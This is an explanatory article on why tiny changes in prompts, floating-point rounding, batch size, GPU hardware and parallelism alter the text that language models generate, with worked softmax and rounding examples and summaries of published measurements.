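# How tiny changes in input and computation alter what language models write

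## How language models write text, and what counts as a tiny change

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting which short piece of text comes next. A neural network makes each prediction through a long calculation with billions of stored numbers, which developers set by training the network on a very large body of text. Each prediction takes in all the text the model has already written, so an early difference between two runs can change what follows. Two runs of the same model on the same question can match word for word for a paragraph, differ at one word, and then reach different answers.

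A change as small as an extra space in the question or a rounding difference in the processor can alter what a model writes. Researchers began studying this mostly because they could not reproduce each other's results, or because they saw a model's test score change when nobody had changed the model. This sensitivity also affects how much an evaluator can learn about a model from one transcript, since the model might have behaved differently if one early word had been different.

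### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are each a word or part of a word, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, put the usual size at 32,000 to 152,000 tokens. At each step the network takes the text so far, meaning the prompt plus everything it has written, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

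pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user can usually set. At T = 1 the formula gives the probabilities the model learned in training, and as T grows without limit every token becomes equally likely, as *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Lowering T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software handles "temperature 0" by always choosing the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

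For example, suppose the prompt is "The weather today is" and only three tokens can follow, with invented logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.0. At T = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 6.69 and 1, which add up to 15.08, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 15.08, or 49.0%.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.0 | 54.4% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| warm | 1.9 | 44.6% | 44.4% | 41.0% |
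| awful | 0.0 | 1.0% | 6.6% | 15.9% |

Greedy decoding takes "sunny". The program appends that token to the text and runs the whole network again on "The weather today is sunny", which might yield "and". Another run might yield "dry". Now suppose two logits in the first step shift by 0.06 each, so that "sunny" has 1.94 and "warm" has 1.96. Greedy decoding then takes "warm", and the network continues a different sentence. The next two tokens may well be "but" and "humid", in which case a shift in the first step alone has changed all three tokens.

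When T is above 0, the program picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how most current software does this, including vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The software draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution for each candidate token, multiplies it by T, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Each token then wins exactly as often as the softmax formula prescribes. With draws of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at T = 1, the totals in the example are 1.8, 2.5 and 0.9, so "warm" wins. At T = 0 the random term is zero, which leaves greedy decoding.

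Computers generate these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The seed and the logits together therefore determine which token is picked. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check whether a company that runs a model for others runs it correctly. A trusted copy of the model, given the same seed, computes which token it would have picked at each position in the company's text. Its picks matched the company's on more than 98% of tokens. Because the random numbers were identical, the mismatches came from small differences in the logits.

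Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment that gave language models a graduate economics exam, with every request set to temperature 0. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, accepted the setting without an error but sampled at their internal default. DeepSeek documents the same behavior for its own reasoning model. Two answers requested from such a model at temperature 0 are therefore still random draws.

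### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the resulting rounding with a simplified format of three decimal digits. The numbers 1230 and 23.4 both fit, but their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250.

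Real formats use binary digits. FP32 takes 32 bits per number and uses 23 for the digits after the leading 1. BF16 takes 16 bits and uses only 7 for those digits, because it keeps as many exponent bits as FP32 and so covers roughly the same range of sizes. FP16 also takes 16 bits, but has 10 digit bits and a narrower range. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) stored the number 1.00012 in all three formats. FP32 gave 1.00012004, while FP16 and BF16 both gave 1.0. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, and the gaps widen as numbers grow. Between 16 and 32 they are 0.125, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 become the same number. Operators accept this because, according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles memory use and running time.

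Because computers round numbers, (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c). In an example from Thinking Machines, a computer works out (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The computer keeps only about sixteen digits of 1e20, so adding 0.1 doesn't change it. But it works out 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

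In BF16, the order of addition can change a sum even when the numbers are less extreme. Yuan and colleagues give the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125 because it is just past the midpoint between 1 and 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1.0 again. In FP32 the two orders give the same result. Using more digits makes such differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose true sum is 0 in 10,000 shuffled orders, using a format with more digits than FP32, and got 102 different answers, all tiny.

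A neural network's arithmetic consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers. The processor divides each list into chunks, adds up each chunk and combines the results, and the order in which it does this is called the reduction order. The order changes when the circumstances of the computation change, for instance when the server handles a different number of requests at once. Many explanations attribute the changes to chance, on the theory that whichever part of the chip finishes first gets added first. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, the results matched to the last bit.

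*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports measurements of the individual instructions that an NVIDIA A100 GPU executes when it runs a model. Most of the important routines do their internal arithmetic in FP32 even when the model nominally runs in 16 bits. This suggests that the rounding error comes mainly from the point where a routine rounds its FP32 result to 16 bits before passing it on. The BF16 sum above exaggerates how often this happens, because it rounds after every addition, but it does show the effect of rounding to 16 bits. A discrepancy in the eighth digit usually disappears, unless the value lies near the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, where rounding can turn the discrepancy into a full BF16 step.

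### Four sources of change

Adding a rounding error ε to the sampling rule gives one expression for everything that decides the next token. The program picks the token i with the largest value of

zᵢ(context) + εᵢ + T · gᵢ

where the context is the prompt, the tokens written so far and anything that outside tools have returned. A small change to a run, or perturbation, has to enter through one of these terms.

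A prompt edit changes the context before the run begins. Unlike the other sources, it would change the logits even on a computer with perfect arithmetic, because the network receives a different input. Whether the logits should change depends on the edit, since adding "not" changes the prompt's meaning a good deal and doubling a space doesn't change it.

Changing the arithmetic changes ε. This happens when a model is switched from BF16 to FP16, and it can happen with a change of inference engine, the software that executes the model. A less obvious case is speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a method that needs little compute draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. In principle the result should equal ordinary greedy decoding. But one pass over several tokens rounds a little differently from several passes over one token each, and in the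 experiments of *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) 161 of 2,700 texts came out different. Such differences from the reference can be repeatable. The texts diverged at only 47 distinct points across 45 prompts, and a given prompt diverged at the same position, to the same token, whichever drafting method was used.

The random draw changes g, through a new seed. It matters only when T is above 0.

When a model acts as an agent, calling tools and reading what they return, the environment can change its context partway through a run. A search engine may rank its results differently from one day to the next, or a log may carry a new timestamp. The computation in two runs can be identical until the model reads the changed output.

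In practice, these sources of variation occur together. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five inference engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, hardware and decoding settings. They traced the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to the engines' defaults for processing logits, which anyone can correct once they know about them. So if a score changes after a switch of engine, that is not by itself evidence that rounding caused the change.

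### The first-divergence index

To compare two runs, write their tokens as y₁, y₂, … and y′₁, y′₂, …. The first-divergence index is the position of the first token at which they differ:

d = min{t : yₜ ≠ y′ₜ}

For "sunny and dry" and "sunny and humid", d = 3. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. Starting at token 103, the model wrote "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8, so d = 103 for any pair with one answer from each group.

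Yuan and colleagues call this measure the "divergence index", as do Pape and colleagues, while Du and colleagues call it the "first divergence step". Conventions differ for runs that never diverge. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023), which used the measure to judge compressed models, assigns them the maximum length. Pape and colleagues also divide the index by the length of the longer text, so that 1 means a perfect match and a value near 0 means the texts diverge almost immediately. Dividing by length is useful when lengths vary, because token 100 is late in a short reply but early in a proof of 10,000 tokens.

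d doesn't measure what happens after two texts split. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, the median first divergence came at token 38 of 100. Two thirds of the texts that diverged went on to share a run of eight tokens with the reference again, and the rest did not. Diverging texts can also end at very different lengths. When Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a small model, on school mathematics problems in BF16 and FP16, 24 of the 59 pairs of answers that diverged had different lengths, with a difference of 236 tokens in one case.

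### One trajectory or the whole distribution

A run's trajectory is its full sequence of tokens, and a perturbation changes the trajectory exactly when d exists. The outcome distribution is the set of probabilities of the possible final answers or behaviours, which researchers estimate by running the model many times. A perturbation can easily change one much more than the other. When the logits in the weather example moved by 0.06, greedy decoding switched from "sunny" to "warm" and the text changed completely. At T = 1, the same shift took "sunny" from 49.0% to 46.2% and "warm" from 44.4% to 47.1%, which few people would notice in a hundred samples.

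Conversely, if the logit of "warm" is lowered from 1.9 to 0.5, greedy decoding still writes "sunny", but the probability of "sunny" at T = 1 rises from 49% to 74%. An unchanged greedy answer therefore does not show that the model's behaviour under sampling is unchanged.

A single output is also a poor guide to a model's output distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even if every token had a 90% chance, one particular text of 100 tokens would turn up about once in 38,000 tries. Two samples from the same prompt will therefore nearly always differ, even without a perturbation. For this reason, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) defines sensitivity as a distance between the output distributions for the original and changed inputs. Its null hypothesis is that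 the two distributions are equal. The test draws a number of answers to each prompt and scores pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. It then compares the similarities among the original answers with those between original and perturbed answers, and reshuffles the answers many times to see how often chance alone produces so large a gap. A negative result means that the test found no shift in meaning, but it doesn't show that the distributions are the same.

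Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, check the specific sequence of tokens. A shared seed leaves an honest provider almost no freedom over which token comes next, so each token is evidence of whether the provider ran the model it claims to run, and 300 tokens are enough to detect a model compressed to 4 bits per number. Tests that compare distributions need no seed and no access to the model's internals, but many different texts will pass them.

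A tiny change in computation can change the text a model writes without changing the outcome. Du and colleagues measured this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks scored by running the code. Qwen2.5-3B wrote token-for-token identical programs in BF16 and FP16 on only 26.2% of tasks, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 97.6%. The model solves about half the tasks, so the results don't agree simply because it always fails. Such stability depends on where the change occurs, because at some positions, known as forking tokens, the choice of one token sharply shifts the distribution of outcomes.

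Yuan and colleagues made both kinds of measurement on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. With greedy decoding in BF16 and one trajectory per problem, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems, across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests the server computes together). When they instead sampled 64 answers per problem and averaged, the standard deviation across six combinations was 0.37 points. Random sampling alone could produce a spread of up to about 1.1 points with that many answers, so this result is no evidence that the hardware changed the distribution. The same test in FP32, where rounding hardly matters, gave a larger spread of 0.74 points. On MATH500, a larger problem set, with four samples per problem, the spread was larger in BF16 than in FP32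 for all four models tested. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to rounding, but the BF16 spread never went much above 0.6 points.

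## Why the same request is computed with different rounding

A user can send the same prompt to the same model twice and get different rounding, the ε in the sampling rule. The older explanation is chance inside the GPU. In September 2025, Thinking Machines proposed that the cause is the number of other requests the server is handling at the time. The evidence favours this second explanation for repeated requests on one machine. Different hardware also changes the rounding.

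### Threads that finish in random order

A GPU program, called a kernel, runs on many cores at once (108 on NVIDIA's A100, 114 on the newer H100), and each core runs many threads, or parallel streams of instructions. If all the threads add their results to one running total, the total depends on which thread gets there first. Yuan and colleagues describe the sum of values v₁ to vₙ this way:

v_π(1) ⊕ v_π(2) ⊕ … ⊕ v_π(n)

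Here ⊕ is addition with rounding, and π is an ordering that depends on how the GPU schedules its threads. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the variation to thread scheduling, memory access and other work running on the GPU.

Rounding can differ between runs when a kernel uses an atomic add, an instruction that lets many cores add to one shared total. The hardware guarantees that every addition is included, but not the order in which they happen. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, wrote a matrix multiplication that merges its partial sums with atomic adds and ran it 50 times on identical inputs. On 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, all 50 results differed, by up to two parts in ten million.

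Thinking Machines objects that a model's forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. If a kernel has 500 lists to add up, each core can take whole lists, so no two cores need to share a total. If it has a single list of 100 numbers, it can split the list into five groups of 20 and then add the five subtotals in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. According to Thinking Machines, the only common language-model operation that is much faster with atomic adds is the backward pass of attention, which occurs in training. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also state in *LLM-42* that forward-pass kernels don't use atomic adds for their sums.

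NVIDIA's documentation mostly supports this. CUB, one of its code libraries, computes sums by default with a fixed tree of additions, which NVIDIA says gives the same bits on every run on one GPU but may give different bits on another. CUB uses atomic adds only if the programmer permits varying results. In the guide to *cuBLAS*, its library for matrix operations, NVIDIA promises identical bits on every run if the software version, the GPU architecture and the number of cores stay the same. This fits the 1,000 identical matrix products that Thinking Machines computed.

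The promise covers only programs that run one stream of GPU work at a time. With several concurrent streams, cuBLAS may switch to a different internal implementation unless the programmer prevents it. Repeating one product in a loop would not reveal this. So a change of implementation can make repeated runs on one GPU differ even without atomic adds.

The experiments presented with the thread-order explanation don't test it. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU type. Fu and colleagues ran each test question alongside randomly chosen other questions in batches of 2 to 16, and they name batch size as the source of variation on a single GPU. Both teams' results therefore fit the second explanation just as well.

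### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

A server computes many requests together in a batch because this is faster. When Gond and colleagues added an eleventh request to a server already handling ten, its total output rose from 845 to 931 tokens per second. Requests arrive and finish all the time, so the batch size can change while the model is writing an answer. The software chooses a kernel, or its settings, to suit the batch size, and different kernels split up the same sum differently.

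*CoRun* (2026) contrasts a batch of one row with a batch of four, where a row holds the numbers for one token. With four rows, the GPU can stay busy without splitting any row's sum. With one row, the kernel has to split the sum among several cores or leave part of the GPU idle. Splitting a sum can change how it rounds. Suppose the row is 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, in a format that keeps three significant digits. A core that adds the numbers from left to right gets 100 after each addition, because 100.4 rounds to 100. If two cores add two numbers each, the first gets 100 and the second gets 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101.

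A server that received exactly the same requests at the same times would give the same answers again. But each user controls only one of those requests, and the load on the server is effectively random to that user. Thinking Machines points out that the same applies to servers running on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

A kernel whose results don't depend on the batch is called batch-invariant. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, define this for a kernel K and an input x, such as the numbers belonging to one request. If x sits at position i in batch B and at position j in batch B′, then K is batch-invariant when

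K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ, bit for bit,

for every x and every pair of valid batches that contain it, on the same hardware and software. The definition covers the size of the batch, its other contents and the position of x within it.

In common kernels, a request's result can depend on the size of the batch but not on the request's position in it. According to Gond and colleagues, these kernels include cuBLAS matrix multiplication and the normalisation kernels that two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, use by default. Moving a request from first to last in a batch of 32 changes nothing, but adding a 33rd request may change the result. The words in the other requests don't affect the rounding in these operations, because the kernel performs the same sequence of additions whatever the numbers are.

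Thinking Machines showed the effect of size by multiplying two matrices, A with 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns, and B with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each was filled with evenly spaced numbers from −1000 to 1000. The first row of the product A × B depends on B and only the first row of A, so a program can compute it alone or take it from the full product. The two results differed by up to 1,669.25 in one entry, about a thousandth of the largest entry in the row.

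These inputs exaggerate the effect. The first row of A contains only numbers close to −1000, while each column of B rises from −1000 to 1000, so the products in the first half of every sum are positive and the second half almost cancels them. A program that adds the products in order reaches a running total of about a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart, but the final result is at most about 1.7 million.

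The effect also appears with more ordinary inputs. Cooper and colleagues filled six matrix shapes from real models with random numbers and compared the first row at twelve batch sizes from 1 to 64. With cuBLAS, the row at each of the other eleven sizes differed from the row in a batch of one, for every shape on all three GPU types they tested. These experiments show only that numbers inside the calculation change. Thinking Machines' experiment with repeated questions about Richard Feynman links such changes to the text a user sees, because all 1,000 answers became identical once the engine used batch-invariant kernels.

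### Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention

Many steps in a network handle each number separately, and in the usual GPU software the batch size doesn't affect their results. Thinking Machines identifies three operations that add up lists of numbers, so their results can change with the batch size.

The simplest is normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a reasonable range. A common form, RMSNorm, takes the list of numbers x that represents one token, divides it by its root mean square and multiplies the result by learned weights w:

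y = w · x / √(mean of x²)

The mean requires one long sum per token. With 200 tokens on a GPU with 108 cores, each core can handle whole tokens, and the order of addition within a token stays the same if the batch grows to 2,000. With 10 tokens, 98 cores would be idle, so an engineer who wants speed will split each token's sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition.

Matrix multiplication has the same problem in two dimensions. The kernel multiplies an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix, where M is the number of tokens in the pass, N is the number of outputs per token and K is the number of products that go into each output. Kernels usually cut the M × N output into tiles and give each tile to one core, which does all the additions for that tile. A 1,024 × 1,024 output cut into 128 × 128 tiles makes only 64 tiles, too few to keep every core of a large GPU busy. In that case,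 the kernel can split the sum over K among several cores and combine the parts, which is called split-K.

In Cooper and colleagues' tests, split-K was 1.9 to 5.6 times as fast as no split on five of the six shapes that occur when a model writes one token at a time for each request. They also tested 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, and on all six shapes each number of parts gave a different result.

The batch size can also affect which instruction a GPU uses to multiply matrices. GPUs have circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a library may use one built for smaller blocks instead. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all. Different instructions may add numbers in different orders internally.

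A model uses attention to draw on earlier text. For each new token, it compares a list of numbers called a query with a key for each token so far, then adds up further lists, called values, weighted by the results. Engines cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The order in which the values are added can depend on how the engine has divided the sequence of tokens.

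For example, Thinking Machines considers a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens were new, they would fit into four blocks, and the additions would happen in a different order. A prompt can be split between cached and new tokens when an engine reads it in several pieces, which is called chunked prefill. The 1,000th token of a sequence might have no cached tokens before it or 999 of them, and a batch-invariant kernel must give the same bits in both cases.

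Splitting is also harder to avoid in attention. While the model is writing, each request usually contributes only one new query token per step, but the sum over its cached tokens can be very long. Kernels therefore often split that sum among cores, and many of them choose the number of parts according to the batch size. One AI-written kernel that Bao and colleagues examined calculates the number from the batch size. If each request has a long cache, its formula splits the sum into 64 parts for a lone request, 9 for a batch of eight and 3 for a batch of 32. FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels for serving models, similarly uses the largest parts that still keep every core busy.

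Bao and colleagues examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance was a meaningful requirement and confirmed violations in 19. A kernel with this problem can still pass ordinary correctness tests because they usually allow small numerical differences.

Speculative decoding changes the shape of the computation too, which fits the differences that *Text Speeding Itself Up* found.

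### Different GPUs and different numbers of GPUs

Even a batch-invariant kernel can give different bits on a different GPU. NVIDIA warns that the same matrix function with the same inputs may not give identical bits if the architecture, the number of threads or the layout in memory changes. Cooper and colleagues gave identical input bits to an A100, an L40S and an H100, which have three different NVIDIA architectures, and counted the matrix shapes for which all three outputs matched.

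| Method of multiplication | Shapes with identical bits on all three GPUs |
|---|---|
| Standard FP32 instructions in a fixed order | 9 of 9 |
| Tensor cores, TF32 format | 0 of 9 |
| cuBLAS in FP32 | 0 of 7 |
| Number of parts chosen to fill each GPU's cores | 2 of 6 |
| Settings from a speed search on each GPU, with standard instructions and a fixed order of adding the parts | 7 of 9 |

The standard instructions follow a published rule for rounding, IEEE 754, so every GPU that implements the rule correctly gives the same bits. Tensor cores have no such specification, and NVIDIA doesn't document how they add numbers internally. Tests by other researchers have found differences between generations. With tensor cores, the A100 and L40S gave the same results for all nine shapes, while the H100's results differed from theirs every time. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to the A100 and L40S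 using the same instruction and the H100 using a different one.

TF32, a format that tensor cores use for FP32 data, keeps only 10 of FP32's 23 digit bits. In these tests its error was about 160 times that of the standard instructions. Users can use TF32 unintentionally. Cooper and colleagues switched it off in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but kernels written in a separate language, Triton, still used it because the PyTorch setting doesn't apply to them.

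With cuBLAS, even the A100 and L40S gave different results for all seven shapes. Cooper and colleagues attributed this to the library's undocumented rules, which can select different kernels on different GPUs. Wherever two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but the largest differences were only 0.3 to 5 millionths of the size of the output.

The number of GPU cores can also affect the result. For the same matrix shape, a rule that sets the number of split-K parts to fill the GPU gave 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because they have 108, 142 and 114 cores. This difference alone may change the order of addition for a user who follows the same instructions with the same software on another GPU.

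Some software tunes itself by timing many settings on the local machine and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one such search, with the same 72 candidates, on all three GPU types, and it chose the same setting on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one A100 changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because two settings were almost equally fast and the timings varied slightly.

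That result overstates how often tuning changes the numbers. The outputs still matched on 7 of the 9 shapes, because most settings affect only speed when the kernel adds the parts in a fixed order with standard instructions. The main exception is the number of parts. In practice, however, tuning can also choose the arithmetic. When Cooper and colleagues allowed this, the search picked TF32 in 26 of 27 cases, and TF32 gave different bits on different GPUs for every shape.

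Splitting one model across several GPUs also changes the order of addition. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, study tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights among GPUs. In some layers each GPU computes complete entries of the output, so the division doesn't affect any sum. But in the last layer of each attention and feed-forward block, each GPU computes only part of every sum. A sum of 4,096 products becomes two sums of 2,048 on two GPUs or eight sums of 512 on eight, and the GPUs then add the partial sums.

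Zhang and colleagues ran the AIME'24 problems on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and got different outputs in all four settings. Batch-invariant kernels do not prevent this, because they fix the order of addition only inside each GPU. Other ways of using several GPUs are safer. Placing different layers on different GPUs leaves every sum intact, and giving each GPU a full copy of the model has the same effect as changing the batch size.

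The measurements of Yuan and colleagues are consistent with this. In their experiments with a reasoning model, the probability of the top token tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. They suggest that small batches need more sequential steps, which would accumulate more error. But kernels are also most likely to split their sums when batches are small, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

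A comparison between machines can also be misleading if the prompts differ. The standard prompt template of Llama 3.2, a family of models from Meta, inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when test runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on GPUs whose outputs would otherwise have matched. They used the same date in every prompt before measuring the effects of the hardware.

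## How a rounding error becomes a different word

The batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs can change how a computation rounds, but most such changes don't alter the text. A rounding error changes a word when two tokens have almost equal logits and the error reverses their order.

### Near-ties

Yuan and colleagues show the five most likely tokens at a point where two BF16 runs on the same question split.

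| Next token | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% |

Run A continued with "know". Run B continued with "have", which led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Yuan and colleagues don't list the logits, but under softmax at T = 1, the gap between two logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities. This calculation, which is not in their paper, gives ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125 for run A and almost exactly 0 for run B. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, "know" led by one step in run A and the two tokens were tied in run B.

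The other three rows fit this reading. The probabilities of "have", "need", "'m" and "'ve" kept the same ratios to one another in both runs, to within half a percent, while the probability of "know" fell by about 12% relative to theirs. Lowering the logit of "know" by 0.125 and leaving the others unchanged would have the same effect.

The gap between the two highest logits is the top-two margin, and a very small margin is a near-tie. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits in one run, and different rounding in another run changes them by δ₁ and δ₂. The order reverses when

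δ₂ − δ₁ > z₁ − z₂

If rounding raises every logit by the same amount, the text stays the same, however large that amount is. At temperatures above 0 with a fixed seed, the choice of word depends on totals that include the random numbers, so rounding can change the word only if the highest totals are nearly tied.

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured both sides of this inequality for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, in BF16. They compared a reference run that processed one token per pass with speculative decoding, in which one pass covered the last accepted token and four drafted ones. At each position they gave both methods the same text and measured how far rounding moved any leading rival's score relative to the top token's. At 99% of 5,253 positions, the shift was at most 0.375, or three steps of 0.125, and the largest was 1.375.

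Khan and Kumar R then let the model write freely in three ways that would match the reference if arithmetic were exact: with speculative decoding, with filler tokens added to the prompt, and with four prompts in one batch. All 296 texts that differed from the reference first did so at a position where the reference margin was 0.375 or less, though only 10.9% of all positions have margins that small. The median margin at the first difference was 0.125 for each method.

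Some of these near-ties become exact ties, because BF16 can round two slightly different logits to the same number. On 45 prompts, Khan and Kumar R redid the calculation with the reference method, but only where speculative decoding had produced an exact tie. The number of prompts with changed text fell from 27 to 15.

More precise number formats reduce the shifts that rounding causes. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much changing the batch shifts the results in six families of models. The shift was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. FP16 has 3 more digit bits than BF16, and FP32 has 13 more than FP16, so these factors (2³ and 2¹³) match a halving of the shift with each extra bit. Rounding can still reverse near-ties in FP32, but the two tokens' scores have to be far closer. When Cooper and colleagues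 multiplied matrices in FP32 on different GPUs, the results differed by about a ten-thousandth of BF16's rounding error. They conclude that different GPUs will usually produce the same tokens at that precision, though this isn't guaranteed.

Sindiramutty also tried to enlarge the margins by fine-tuning a model with a penalty for small ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this cut token flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The drop in flips is what we would expect if small margins cause them, although fine-tuning changes more than the margins.

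Margins also depend on the kind of model. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap in probability between the top two tokens is often very small in reasoning models. They see this as the main reason such models are sensitive to rounding.

### How an error passes through the layers

An error in an early layer must pass through every later layer before it can affect the logits. Nearly all language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and update the list in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Normalisation scales the numbers before each block, and a residual connection adds the block's input to its output. The lists between layers are called hidden states.

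In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) calculated how much each of these parts can amplify a small change. For each part, they computed the matrix of derivatives, which converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the output, and found the largest factor by which this matrix can multiply the size of a change. A factor above 1 means the part can amplify an error.

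The feed-forward block had an amplification factor above 1 in every layer. Even when the disturbance was in a random direction, the block amplified it on average in all but the first few layers. Attention's factor was also above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so a text four times as long would roughly double it. A disturbance changes both the values that attention averages and the weights of that average. Jaca and colleagues attribute the amplification that varies with the text to the weights.

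Normalisation can shrink a disturbance. If an earlier block has doubled a token's numbers, normalisation halves them, along with any disturbance in them. It also removes the part of a disturbance that only scales all the numbers equally. But the residual connection carries the disturbance around the block, including the part that normalisation removed, so an error can persist through many layers.

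Jaca and colleagues disturbed one token's embedding and followed the disturbance through the whole network. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. The disturbance's size in the middle layers was almost proportional to its initial size (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 means exact proportion), so the network amplified disturbances of different sizes by roughly the same factor. But very small disturbances all reached about the same size in the middle layers, which matched the gap between neighbouring numbers in FP16, the format in which the model ran.

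Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied disturbances near and below the rounding error. They used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, two open models, mostly in FP32. They moved the embedding x of a prompt by a distance ε in a direction v and measured how far the final hidden state f moved for each unit of distance:

‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

For a smooth function, this ratio settles at a fixed value as ε shrinks, and the value depends on the direction. Islam and colleagues instead found three regimes:

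- In the constant regime, the change is so small that it vanishes in rounding, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives the first rounding and rounding errors dominate the result. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰, directions that should differ enormously in sensitivity showed similar growth through the layers, and so did a random direction.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change outweighs the rounding errors. With ε at 0.1, the most sensitive directions in theory were also the most sensitive in practice.

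The boundary of the constant regime depended mostly on the number format. Islam and colleagues tested 4,096 directions with theoretical sensitivities from 615 to nearly 0, and found that the largest move that left the output unchanged was around 10⁻¹⁰ in all of them. The regimes began at larger values of ε in BF16 and at much smaller ones in a 64-bit format.

Islam and colleagues also moved prompt embeddings in tiny steps and computed the change in output per unit of distance for each step. They used 100 prompts from each of two datasets for Llama and 10 from each for GPT-OSS. Most steps changed nothing, and a few caused a sudden jump, so the median was 0 for both models on both datasets, while the means ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

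These means look alarming because each one divides a jump by a tiny step. The hidden state stayed within 0.015 of its starting point in all four combinations. In three of them, the smallest margin between the top two tokens matched the average margin to four decimal places, so the jumps hardly affected the choice of token. The average margins were between 0.54 and 0.98, far too wide for changes this small to reverse the order of the top two tokens.

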